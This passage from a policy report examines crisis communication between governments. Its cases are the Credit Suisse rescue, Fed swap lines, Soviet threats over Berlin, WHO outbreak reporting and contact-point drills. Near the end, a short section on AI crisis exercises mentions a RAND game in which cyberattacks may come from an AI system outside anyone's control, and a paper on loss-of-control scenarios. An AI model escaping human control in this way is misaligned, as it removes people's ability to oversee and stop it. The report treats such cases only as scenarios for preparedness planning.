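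Members also prepare a plan for resolution, which means managing a bank's failure so that its essential services continue while shareholders and creditors, not taxpayers, bear the losses. The main tool is the bail-in, in which the authorities cancel the old shares and convert the bank's bonds into new shares, so the bondholders become its owners and the bank has fresh capital.

The most important change for foreign governments was probably where the bail-in happens. Under a single-point-of-entry plan, the home authority acts only on the company at the top of the group. Losses in foreign subsidiaries pass up to it, and the subsidiaries stay open. In the invented example, this removes most of the 30 that the host country would lose by trusting the parent, so the host has much less reason to freeze the money.

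### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse and three American regional banks, which together had more than $1 trillion in assets, failed or needed rescue in 2023, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026). Credit Suisse was the first bank on which governments could have used a full cross-border plan.

FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, began calling intensive meetings of Credit Suisse's crisis management group in summer 2022. In early October, after rumours on social media, clients withdrew up to 12–15 billion francs a day. The bank had about 230 billion francs in easily sold assets, and it survived. Over the next five months, the group prepared a bail-in. FINMA valued the bank twice, discussed the results with its foreign counterparts, and sent them English translations of its draft orders so that they could prepare to recognise the orders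 at home.

FINMA also brought in two more American regulators in November 2022. One of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), joined only after its commissioners had agreed to the terms of the cooperation agreements, which took some time. The SEC would have been very unlikely to get that clearance on a Sunday in March. By then FINMA had cut the time it needed to launch the plan from 7–10 days to five.

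The second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, days after the American bank failures. Near-final documents reached the group's members on the Saturday. If the authorities had used them, more than 50 billion francs of bonds would have become capital, and Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with roughly three times the capital ratio it had reported for the end of 2022. The foreign authorities said they were ready.

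On Sunday the Swiss government announced instead that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would take over Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion of losses after UBS had taken the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered two credit lines of up to 100 billion each. An emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote. FINMA also wiped out 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds, of a type designed to be written off in such a crisis.

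The Swiss authorities chose the takeover partly because Credit Suisse had lost its clients' trust. The bank still met its capital requirements when clients fled, and officials doubted that even a very well capitalised Credit Suisse could win them back on its own on Monday morning. They also feared that imposing large losses on bondholders, a week after the American failures, would spread panic. FINMA regards resolution as a last resort, and UBS had offered an alternative. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

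Converting the bonds into shares also raised legal doubts. American investors held many of the bonds, and American law treats such a conversion as a sale of securities. The sale must either be registered, which requires a long document with audited accounts, or qualify for an exemption, which the SEC cannot confirm in advance. FINMA believed it had found a lawful method, but SEC staff still expected difficulties.

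People disagree about whether the fear of panic was justified. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large investors, most of whom had expected a bail-in and blamed Credit Suisse's troubles on the bank itself. A Swiss expert group reported that most of the foreign authorities and private institutions it asked thought a global crisis much less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. However, neither they nor the investors would have been accountable to the Swiss public for a mistake.

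The FSB concluded that the episode confirmed the soundness of its framework, because a workable plan was available. Its judgment should be discounted somewhat, since it wrote the standard and its members handled the rescue. Swiss reviewers were harsher. One professor called the resolution measures "inadequate", and the expert group found them inflexible, according to the Swiss Bankers Association's *Credit Suisse resolution could have worked*. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning shortly before the rescue. That was reasonable evidence that officials could carry out the plan, but much weaker evidence that ministers would want them to.

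The preparation was still useful. Officials had already drafted a law for emergency public lending, so the government could adopt it by decree over the weekend. FINMA says it would have imposed the bail-in that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. Credit Suisse's shareholders would have received nothing in a bail-in, which probably strengthened the government's bargaining position. But the planners had prepared only the bail-in. They had ruled out selling such a large bank whole, so the Swiss had to improvise the merger.

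The group served countries outside it less well. FINMA had briefed supervisors in Asia, where markets would open first. But the bondholders lost everything while the shareholders kept something, which reversed the usual order and alarmed investors in similar bonds elsewhere. The Bank of England, Hong Kong's monetary authority and the EU's resolution board had to issue statements to reassure them.

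The weekend before, the Bank of England had sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC in under 72 hours, with little planning for that particular firm. The subsidiary was much smaller than Credit Suisse, and one country's authorities could decide what happened to it. For Credit Suisse, the crisis management group shared information and cleared obstacles but did not vote on the outcome. Switzerland made the decision, and the foreign members could only prepare for whichever option it chose.

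### Friends with money to lend

A sceptic can object that all of these bodies join friendly regulators, that the successful ones had money to offer, and that rivals would have neither the goodwill nor the money. The swap lines partly support this. The Fed chose its partners, and it consulted the Treasury and the State Department before adding Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. It turned Iceland down in the month Iceland's banks collapsed, and Chile, Indonesia and Peru also asked without success. China's central bank was not among the fourteen that received lines. Donald Kohn, then the Fed's vice-chairman, later called it "uncomfortable" to judge other countries' policies.

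But the joint deal for Fortis failed even though it was between two founding members of the European Union. Iceland and Britain were NATO allies, yet in October 2008 Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. Allies cooperated when each gained from it, as with the swap lines and Dexia, and fought when one could push its losses onto the other. Rivals may also gain from cooperating in a financial emergency, because each has banks and investors exposed to the other.

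The United States and China have acted on this interest in a small way. In August 2024 the U.S. Treasury and the People's Bank of China exchanged letters on coordinating during financial stress, and lists of people to contact. *China-U.S. financial working group holds fifth meeting*, published on China's Belt and Road Portal, adds that technical experts reported on subjects including how to wind up globally important banks. Neither side promised money. Nothing public shows that either has used the lists in an emergency, so the exchange is evidence that rivals will prepare for a crisis together, but not yet that they will act together in one.

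Swap lines between friendly countries also depend on politics. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Fed from 2026, told a senator in writing that the Fed's independence is greatest in setting interest rates, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Fed* (2026), a Greek report. On international finance, he wrote, the Fed would work with the administration and Congress. Zawya's *World awaits new Fed Chair's vision on independence* found foreign central bankers uneasy, though most expected no big change soon because the lines also protect the American economy. The administration had already given Argentina a $20 billion credit line before an election there. *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers* (Bove, 2026) reports a think tank's warning that using dollars as a foreign policy tool could undermine the currency's special status.

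The five standing swap lines come up for renewal every year, and some members of the Fed's committee suggested in 2026 that they should run for longer. If the White House also had to approve each drawing, a foreign central bank could no longer be sure on a Sunday night that it would have dollars to lend on Monday.

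## What the statistical studies found

Economists can study swap lines by measuring prices. For other channels, researchers can count things such as threats in diplomatic telegrams or the days between an outbreak's first patient and the first public report. These counts can include the uneventful weeks and minor outbreaks that historians and journalists skip. Most of the disagreement is about cause and effect.

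### Soviet threats over Berlin

From 1958 to 1963 the Soviet Union pressed the United States, Britain and France to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. Khrushchev issued ultimatums, Soviet officials made threats in private, and soldiers stopped Allied convoys. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) examines which of these convinced American officials that Moscow was willing to use force.

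Many scholars who build on Fearon's work expect private threats to count least and public threats to count most, because a leader who backs down from a public threat loses face at home. Katagiri and Min suspected that private statements would count for more than public ones. A public speech has to address several audiences at once, and officials could hardly keep up with the volume of public statements. American monitors recorded more than 10,700 Soviet broadcasts and press releases about Berlin in those six years.

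Katagiri and Min used translations of these broadcasts and releases as the record of public statements. For private statements, they used almost 4,000 State Department documents, mostly telegrams from American diplomats. More than 3,700 White House documents showed what American officials thought. The researchers split all the texts into 300-word passages and classified about 1,900 by hand according to whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force. A statistical model trained on these passages to recognize words associated with threats then classified the other 35,000. For actions, they collected 91 hostile events from newspaper reports, including 81 in which soldiers had stopped convoys or transports.

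They then compared the weeks of the crisis. The table shows how much each additional threat or hostile act raised the weekly number of White House documents expressing concern, which averaged about 2.5. It counts only statements by senior Soviet figures and allows for American elections and other disputes between the two countries. The numbers are from the paper's April 2018 draft, and some differ slightly in the published version.

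| Signal | Effect in the same week | Total effect over time |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | +4.5% | +11.6% |
| Private threat | +2.1% | +5.4% |
| Public threat | +1.1% | +2.8% |

A private threat had roughly half the effect of a hostile act, and the effect of public threats was too small to distinguish from chance. All the effects were modest. It took seven or eight private threats from senior figures to produce one extra document expressing worry.

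This is mildly encouraging for a confidential line, because Washington did not ignore what it heard in private, even though a speaker risks little by speaking privately. The speaker's rank also mattered. When Katagiri and Min included every telegram, whatever the speaker's rank, the total effect of a private threat fell by about 70 per cent. A confidential line is therefore probably more effective if it carries a few messages from senior leaders than if it carries many from lower officials. But actions moved American opinion most, so a government with an important message would do well to back it with an action the other side can see, as Johnson did with the Sixth Fleet in June 1967.

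Actions can also mislead. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Nixon administration put American forces on DEFCON 3 to show resolve to the Soviet Union, but many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Katagiri and Min credit private messages with ending the standoff, though they use the episode as an illustration, and it is not part of their data.

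The Berlin results are seriously limited as evidence about crisis channels because they concern threats, and a government may well find an enemy's private threat easier to believe than its private apology. Almost all of the documents also predate the Moscow–Washington line. Some of the "private statements" reached Washington second-hand, such as Khrushchev's remarks to the West German ambassador in September 1962. When worried documents increased in the same week as a private threat, a third event could have caused both. Katagiri and Min got similar results when they compared each week's documents with the previous week's signals, which reduces this last concern somewhat.

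### How quickly outbreaks come to light

WHO publishes a notice when it learns of an important outbreak. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) used these notices to estimate when each outbreak began, when somebody discovered it and when the public first heard of it. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with five more years of data.

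| | Chan and colleagues, 1996–2009 | Kluberg and colleagues, 1996–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | 281 | 347 |
| Median days from start to discovery | 23 | 20 |
| Median days from start to public report | 32 | 32 |
| Average yearly improvement in discovery | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Average yearly improvement in public reporting | 6.2% | 2.5% |

Delays in discovering outbreaks and reporting them publicly fell, but progress slowed after 2009, and public reporting improved less than discovery. Before the new health rules took effect in June 2007, two or three outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterward none did. Delays also varied widely by region. The median outbreak in Africa took 27 days to discover and 43 to be reported publicly, compared with 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific, and public reporting in Africa barely improved.

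It is much harder to tell whether the rules caused the improvement. Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after June 2007 and found a hazard ratio of 1.84 for discovery, meaning that on any given day an undiscovered outbreak was 84 per cent more likely to be discovered than before. They call this an 84 per cent reduction in delay, but if the ratio held every day, the typical delay would fall by about 46 per cent. The ratio for public reporting was only 1.18, which could be due to chance.

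When the dividing line was moved to June of other years, the difference in discovery speed was greatest for 2005, two years before the rules applied. Governments had agreed the text in May 2005 and some may have started early, so this does not rule out an effect. But a long trend can also look like the effect of a new law. If discovery simply became 5.5 per cent faster every year, with no jump, and outbreaks were spread evenly over the 19 years, the later group would still look about 1.7 times as fast as the earlier one, wherever the dividing line fell.

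Other things changed in the same years. SARS frightened governments in 2003, and online systems that scan the news for outbreaks were spreading. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* connects shorter delays with internet use and a freer press. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* does credit the rules with narrowing the time gap between unofficial reports of two kinds of flu and WHO's own. However, it warns that a sharp drop in 2003, before the rules existed, may have distorted its results.

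The health rules may have done some good that these figures miss, because the researchers timed the first public report and not the confidential notice to WHO. A government that began telling WHO a week earlier but still told the public on the same day would show no improvement. The figures could also make governments look better than they were, because they leave out any outbreak that WHO never published. Faster discovery is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a member of Chan's team said in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* that there was not yet evidence that faster discovery improved outcomes.

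### Fear of closed borders

Before the travel bans of the Ebola and Omicron outbreaks, 47 countries imposed trade and travel restrictions during the 2009 flu pandemic against WHO advice (Worsnop 2016, *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*). Worsnop thinks that leaders use restrictions as political cover, so that voters cannot accuse them of doing nothing. If so, WHO will not stop them by saying that restrictions are useless.

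It is harder to establish whether fear of such barriers delays reports. Worsnop later studied how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. The evidence pointed to unwillingness to report as a cause of delay, along with poor laboratories and weak surveillance. Most of the effort to speed up reporting goes into better surveillance, which does little when a government already knows about an outbreak and prefers to wait. Governments don't record that they kept quiet to protect their airlines, so researchers have to infer the motive from which countries report late.

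More recent work takes up the power that WHO gained to publish news of an outbreak without the affected government's consent. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, begins with a model in which powerful countries respond to a severe outbreak with aid and with bans. Once they are sure that it is severe, the amounts are

aid = (1 + α) ÷ γ and bans = (1 − α) ÷ λ

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the affected country is tied to the powerful ones, and γ and λ reflect the cost of giving aid and imposing bans. Powerful countries help a close partner more and ban it less, because its losses spread to them. When WHO can't publish alone, a government gains by reporting only if the aid is worth more than the bans cost it.

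With invented costs of γ = 4 and λ = 2, a close partner (α = 0.8) gets aid of 0.45 and bans of 0.1, so it reports. A distant country (α = 0.2) gets aid of 0.3 and bans of 0.4, so it stays silent. If WHO will publish anyway, the distant country faces the bans whether or not it reports, and is slightly better off reporting first. In the notification inequality set out earlier, publication by WHO corresponds to a higher chance of discovery.

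Ge collected 2,874 WHO outbreak notices from 1996 to 2020 and counted them by country and year for 151 countries up to 2019. Ge measured each country's distance from the United States by how differently the two voted at the United Nations. After 2005, reports rose more from countries that were more distant from the United States. For each extra point of distance on the voting scale, the increase was about 8 per cent in the simplest calculation and 38 per cent in one that allowed each country its own changing trend. These percentages apply to the number of reports plus one, because three-quarters of the entries were zero. Since the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference.

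Ge used a separate medical database to check whether distant countries had simply had worse outbreaks, and the increase in their notices held. They probably weren't just sending more updates on each outbreak either, because they sent fewer notices per outbreak after the change. The effect of WHO's new freedom to publish is harder to rule out, since it could raise the number of notices even if governments were no more forthcoming. However, the result also held when Ge dropped notices that gave no sign of government cooperation. Ge counted reports but did not measure how quickly they were made, so the paper doesn't show whether anyone reported sooner.

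Dating is a problem in Ge's study, as it is in the work on reporting delays. Ge treats the reform as starting in 2005, partly because SARS had already shown governments that WHO would speak out without permission. That is reasonable, but the experience of SARS in 2003 may have changed behaviour as much as the legal text did.

Ge used COVID-19 to study the bans themselves, because every country had cases and none could escape restrictions simply by having no outbreak. Governments tended to impose stronger travel bans on countries that voted differently from them at the United Nations. Trade ties and geographical distance mattered much less. If that pattern is general, publishing without consent brings more reports from politically isolated countries, but those countries then face the heaviest bans and receive the least help.

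### Did swap lines make dollars cheaper?

A European bank that needs dollars can borrow euros and swap them for dollars with a private lender, agreeing to swap back later. This costs about the same as borrowing dollars directly when markets work normally, but more when dollars are scarce. The extra cost, or dollar premium, is a good measure of how hard it is to get dollars abroad. Economists call it a deviation from covered interest parity.

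*Central Bank Swap Lines* (Bahaj and Reis, 2021) shows why a swap line should put a ceiling on the premium banks pay to borrow dollars privately. Suppose a bank can borrow dollars from the ECB at 1 percentage point above the normal dollar rate, and the ECB pays 0.75 points less on deposits than its main interest rate. The bank can lend the dollars to another bank that is short of them, take euros in exchange, and deposit the euros at the ECB. This trade costs 1.75 points, so it makes a profit whenever the premium is higher than that. Banks would keep doing it until the premium fell to 1.75 points. Cutting the charge on dollars to 0.5 points would lower the ceiling to 1.25 points.

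In November 2011, the Fed and its partner central banks cut the surcharge on swap-line loans from a full percentage point to half a point. Bahaj and Reis compared the premiums for borrowing dollars before and after the cut, for currencies whose central banks had a swap line and similar currencies whose central banks did not. A worldwide dollar shortage would have affected both groups, so a difference between them probably came from the swap lines. Bahaj and Reis also argue that the timing was close to accidental, because it depended on how long the central banks took to negotiate. The average premium fell for currencies with a line, and very high premiums became rarer.

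A second test relied on timing. From 2016 the premium jumped at the end of each quarter, which economists usually attribute to rules that make banks reluctant to lend on those dates. Until 2020 the central banks usually offered swap-line dollars only once a week. The premium spiked in the days between these offers and dropped sharply on the day banks received the last dollars lent before the quarter's end. The policy had not changed, so the days differed only in whether the dollars were available.

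Cheaper dollars also affected investment. After the 2011 cut, banks whose central banks had a line bought more dollar corporate bonds, compared with banks that had no access and with bonds in other currencies. The prices of the dollar bonds they traded also rose. There was weaker evidence that shares in the banks that benefited outperformed those of other banks.

Bahaj and Reis provide the strongest statistical evidence for any crisis channel, but it comes from outside the worst crisis. They exclude 2007–09 because they consider it hopeless to isolate the effect of the swap lines when so much else was happening. Earlier researchers found that premiums in those years moved with the opening and use of the lines. This is consistent with the lines lowering premiums but doesn't prove it, since the central banks opened them because premiums were rising. The lower premiums in 2011 also don't show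 how many banks would have failed in 2008 without the Fed's dollars.

The ceiling on these price gaps is also imperfect. Kloks (2025) finds that obstacles to getting dollars make it harder for foreign banks to close the gaps. The evidence also covers only the Fed's swap lines with a few rich partners, whereas by 2020 there were about 170 lines between pairs of central banks, many of them with China's.

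### The missing hotline data

No public dataset covers direct lines in the same way. Even if governments released a full list of hotline uses, researchers would also need the occasions when a government could have called and didn't, as India could have in March 2022. They would have to list incidents from other sources, such as naval logs and records of disputes, and then check whether a line existed, whether anyone tried it, and how long an answer took. Starting from known calls would repeat the bias of the outbreak figures, which leave out whatever nobody reported.

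The two swap-line comparisons suggest a way to look for an effect of hotlines. Bahaj and Reis could use days when the swap line was shut for reasons unrelated to the market. Hotlines also break down by accident, and a log of faults would show which emergencies fell on a day without a working line. But serious crises are so rare that none may have coincided with a fault. Deliberate closures, like those between the Koreas, are more common, but researchers can learn little from them because the quarrel that closes the line also causes the incidents.

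An experiment would avoid that problem. Organisers could run the same simulated crisis many times, give a line to some teams chosen at random, and compare how often teams with and without one went to war. Specialists knew of no such experiment in 2022, and none seems to have appeared since. Cost is probably one reason. If 30 per cent of teams without a line went to war and 20 per cent of teams with one did, the organisers would need about 290 games with a line and 290 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the line cut the share to 10 per cent, they would need about 60 of each. Even a cheap experiment would have the same weakness as drills, because players have no real accident to hide.

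## Tests, drills and surveys of the people who run the channels

The organisers of a test can choose an event, send it to many government offices at once and compare the answers. Researchers who study real outbreaks cannot present every government with the same emergency.

### Whether officials recognise a trigger

A government must report an outbreak if it answers yes to two of WHO's four questions, so the rule works well only if officials in different countries answer them similarly. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this with ten invented events in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They invited 193 national focal points, the offices that report to WHO, and 142 completed the survey between November 2009 and January 2010. The events included pneumonia that killed hospital staff, arsenic in drinking water, a moderate rise in dengue fever and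 an accident that caused burns. For each event, the offices answered the four questions and said whether WHO should be told. Seven public health experts judged the same events separately.

On six of the ten events, between 76 and 91 per cent of the offices chose to notify. On the other four, only 54 to 60 per cent gave the most common answer, so two countries facing the same outbreak could easily have made opposite decisions.

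The offices over-reported more often than they under-reported. The typical office recognised four of the five events that the experts thought called for a report, but left out only two of the four that they thought did not. The experts could not agree on the remaining event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Officials often disagreed about whether an event posed a significant risk of international spread. A new pneumonia, for example, might spread around the world but be in only one hospital on the day of the decision, and the question doesn't make clear which of these facts matters more.

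Almost two-thirds of the offices broke the two-answer rule at least once, mostly by answering yes to two or more questions and then deciding not to report the event. This made their decisions more accurate. Had they followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have left only one of the four harmless events unreported, and it would not have caught significantly more of the serious ones. It was sensible for officials to use their judgement to correct a rule that calls for too many reports, but a government that wants to avoid reporting an event can use the same freedom.

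Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested the questions on 175 events from past decades in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012). One investigator applied the two-answer rule strictly, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of concern and 80 of the other 129, so nearly two in three reports would have been false alarms.

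That proportion depends on how common real emergencies are. In this sample, about one event in four was of international concern. If only one in twenty had been, the same error rates would have produced about 12 false alarms for every real one. Edelstein and colleagues accept the false alarms because missing a dangerous outbreak is worse, and because WHO receives few reports. A government that received about 12 harmless warnings from a rival for each real one might be less patient.

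The two trials suggest different fixes. Edelstein and colleagues would define "serious" and "unusual" more tightly, because the investigator and the experts agreed on those questions only about half the time. They agreed 81 per cent of the time on international spread and 96 per cent on travel and trade restrictions, but this may partly be because those outcomes are rare, so an investigator who always answered no would usually be right. Haustein and colleagues would also clarify what counts as a significant risk of spread, and their evidence on this is better because it comes from the officials who have to decide.

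### What stops focal points from reporting

Although officials reported too readily in a trial, a WHO audit from the same period found that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues suspected that poor surveillance, poor communication or politics within each country was preventing reports.

Packer, Halabi and colleagues surveyed the National Focal Point offices in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared (*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 2021). Of the 196 offices, 121 answered at least part of the survey. Most of the offices were in health ministries. Nearly 60 per cent of the respondents had worked there for five years or more, and 93 per cent said they were mostly or entirely familiar with their duties.

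More than 35 per cent of the officials surveyed said that officials in other ministries had to clear a notification before it went to WHO, and 41 per cent said that a lack of authority affected how promptly they reported. Nearly 10 per cent had no access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed. Only 55 per cent thought that most of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to contact them. More than 10 per cent had no system for being reachable at all hours, although the International Health Regulations require it.

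The respondents also rated other possible causes of delay.

| Cause of delay | Share who said it mattered |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the report | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |

Some officials who were confident about their duties were evidently still unsure how to report, which is a reason to discount the 93 per cent a little. Trade also ranks lower than the evidence on travel bans would suggest. That may be because the survey went to health officials, while the people who worry most about trade probably work in the ministries that grant clearance. A respondent who fears what WHO will do with a report may be worried about what other governments will do when WHO passes it on.

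About 28 per cent of offices said they usually took 48 to 72 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event was notifiable, although the limit is 24 hours. Only 5 per cent said they had ever decided not to report a possible emergency, and one of these gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". Even an anonymous survey is a poor way to count concealment, since an official has little reason to admit to it and may not know when a minister stopped a report. Packer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their figures on clearance are more believable, because officials would not mind admitting that they need a colleague's signature.

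### Whether anyone answers

The simplest drill is a contact check, often called a ping test. An organiser sends a message to every contact point and measures how long each takes to reply. The check finds telephone numbers that no longer work and officials who have changed jobs, but it doesn't test anyone's judgement. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found that only a few of the secretariats that keep lists of contact points ran ping tests.

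The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contact points for cyber incidents in May 2024. Twice a year its staff message everyone listed and ask them to confirm within 48 hours. Between 60 and 70 per cent replied in the tests of June and December 2024, according to Pleil's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (2025). Digital Watch, which follows internet policy, reported that the December test was successful and that 116 countries had joined the directory. If countries replied at the same rate as individual contacts, only about four in ten of the UN's 193 members replied, even with two days to do so. Some of those who didn't reply may have read the message and seen no point in answering a test, but in an emergency the sender couldn't tell whether a contact who didn't reply had read the message.

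The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, has checked its members' cyber contacts since 2016. By 2020 all but one member had named a contact, up from about 60 per cent in 2015 (OSCE 2022). The checks usually take place twice a year. Some ask contacts only to confirm their details within 24 hours, while others give them up to 48 hours to work with other countries on an invented incident. Pleil calls the response rate good overall, but outsiders can't verify this because the OSCE shares the results only with its members and without naming countries. Anonymity probably makes governments more willing to take part, but it also means that governments that never answer face no embarrassment.

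The OSCE also brings its contacts together once a year so that they know one another. The fourth meeting drew 86 contacts from 51 states, and the sixth drew 63 people from 41 states. Two meetings are too few to show a decline, but the OSCE writes in *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact* that the network has "significant untapped potential". Some members have used it for real incidents. The Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022. In both cases the sender was the victim, which makes a warning much easier to send.

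WHO's office for the Western Pacific has the longest public record of drills. In *Exercise Crystal*, Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) analysed 16 drills held between 2008 and 2024. On average, 99 per cent of the participating countries and territories could be reached by e-mail but only 64 per cent by telephone, even though organisers could use alternative numbers that participants had supplied. Reaching people by telephone has not become easier over the years. E-mail is adequate for a slow outbreak, but in an emergency at night someone has to hear the telephone ring.

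Exercise Crystal also requires the offices to notify WHO of an invented event and, in most years, to contact another ministry or agency at home. The table shows five of the drills.

| Year | Scenario | Reached by telephone | Notified WHO | Contacted another ministry or agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New coronavirus | 29% | 79% | 64% |
| 2018 | Deliberate release of a bacterium | 83% | 87% | 53% |
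| 2022 | New flu virus | 50% | 96% | 88% |
| 2023 | Radiological event | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| 2024 | Virus spread by insects | 60% | 57% | 66% |

Goddard and colleagues conclude that notification has improved over time. It has improved since 2011, when only 28 per cent of participants sent a notification, but the 2024 figure was the lowest since then. Participants were responding in 2024, as 89 per cent of them sent WHO information to share with other governments. Perhaps many did not think the event met the trigger for notification, as in the trial by Haustein and colleagues.

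The offices did worst at contacting other agencies when the event was unfamiliar. Eleven of the 16 drills simulated a respiratory virus, which health officials know how to handle. A radiological event or a deliberate attack requires them to call people they seldom deal with, and only about half did so in those drills. An office that has practised mostly with flu may therefore be less ready than its average score suggests.

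### Exercises that test decisions

The IAEA organises its drills in three tiers. The smallest check whether contact points respond, and the middle ones test particular tasks, such as filling in the official forms or arranging help. The largest, called ConvEx-3, take place every few years and simulate an accident over a day and a half. The October 2021 exercise was set at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the June 2025 exercise at the Cernavodă plant in Romania. Each involved about 75 countries and at least ten international organisations.

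Parts of the 2025 exercise addressed weaknesses that real accidents had exposed. Bulgaria and Moldova worked with Romania on protecting people near the borders, whereas in 2011 foreign governments had given their citizens in Japan conflicting advice. The organisers also simulated social media, so officials had to answer rumours while still working out what had happened.

The IAEA has published much less about the faults its exercises found, and the exercises can miss serious ones. It ran a ConvEx-3 exercise centred on a Mexican nuclear plant in July 2008, less than three years before Fukushima, yet many governments failed to acknowledge the 2011 alert. An exercise in which every country takes part through its official contact point is also unlikely to reveal what went wrong in Tokyo, where the Prime Minister's office had taken over from the regulator.

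WHO's Exercise Polaris, held over two days in April 2025, focused on sharing staff and expertise. More than 15 countries and some 20 health agencies and networks responded to an invented virus spreading around the world. They activated their emergency centres, exchanged information and practised sending specialists to one another. A second, larger exercise in December used an invented bacterium. In its public accounts, WHO mostly praised the cooperation, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

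An exercise that finds a fault is of little use unless somebody fixes it. In October 2016, Exercise Cygnus rehearsed the British government's response to a severe flu pandemic, and its report concluded that the country's plans were insufficient. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had not finished acting on most of the report's 22 lessons. The scenario was also too narrow, because British plans were built around flu and did not allow for a disease that people could spread widely without symptoms.

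Bank regulators' exercises have the advantage of including the people who would make the real decisions. In October 2014 the American and British finance ministers and central bank governors met in Washington to talk through the hypothetical failure of a large bank operating in both countries. The euro area's authorities later joined, and the three sides met again in 2019 and 2022. The official statements list who attended and give the aim as understanding one another's rules. They don't describe the scenario or any faults found, perhaps because investors would try to guess which bank the officials had in mind.

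Having ministers attend drills is useful because they may not choose the plan that officials have prepared, as happened with Credit Suisse. Even ministers who have taken part may change their minds once markets are actually falling.

### Simulated AI crises

Governments have done much less of this for AI. In 2024 CISA, the US cyber defense agency, ran two tabletop exercises in which it and technology companies talked through attacks on AI systems. It used what it learned to write a guide, published in January 2025, to what companies and government should tell each other during such an incident. The exercises clearly led to an improvement, but sharing information under the guide is voluntary, and the exercises mainly covered cooperation between American agencies and firms.

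RAND, an American research institute, posed a harder problem in a 2025 game called "Robot Insurgency". Players acted as senior security officials advising the president during a wave of damaging cyberattacks from an unclear source. Their response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system outside anyone's control. A crisis channel could matter a great deal in this situation, because an American president would first want to ask Beijing whether China was responsible. But China could deny responsibility whether or not the denial was true, so technical evidence that American experts could check for themselves would help more.

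*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) describes a pilot done entirely on paper, without officials. The team wrote scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, the use of AI in biological threats, and its use in cyber threats. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that came to mind, they tried to find one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They cite as a warning an American planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 official scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of needs towards it.

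The team then asked which powers a government would need in each scenario, and whether it could use them in time without special preparation. In the great majority of cases it could not. Existing institutions could handle part of the biological and cyber scenarios. They covered loss-of-control scenarios least, and in some of those, 12 of the 13 powers the team rated had no substitute, so a government lacking any one of the 12 would fail. The ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy the team considered.

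These results are preliminary, as Mengesha and colleagues say themselves. They rated only 13 of 65 powers, no rating had more than two assessors, and the assessors were the researchers. The pilot may be most useful as a way to choose scenarios for a real exercise with officials. There seems to be no public record of American and Chinese officials rehearsing an AI incident together. (A separate trial of how consistently people apply proposed AI triggers comes later, with the designs for a channel.)

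### What drills leave out

Participants in a large exercise usually know the date well in advance, so they can put their best people on duty, clear their diaries and check that the telephone works. Organisers can prevent this by sending messages without notice, at night or during a public holiday, and participants would probably perform worse.

People can also try harder in a real emergency than in a drill. WHO held no Exercise Crystal in 2009, because a flu pandemic had begun and the focal points were already in frequent contact with WHO. In June 1967 Johnson's staff sent replies faster as the danger grew. A contact who ignores a routine test may well answer a message about a reactor fire, so a 65 per cent reply rate in a test doesn't mean that a third of governments would miss a real warning.

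The larger gap is that answering a drill has no political consequences. An official who reports an invented outbreak won't see airlines cancel flights or a minister demand an explanation. Haustein and colleagues suspected that their respondents may have found over-reporting more acceptable than under-reporting, which could partly explain why their trial differed from practice, where WHO was getting few early warnings. The Chinese staff who took test calls on the military telephone link could have passed every contact check during the silences described earlier.

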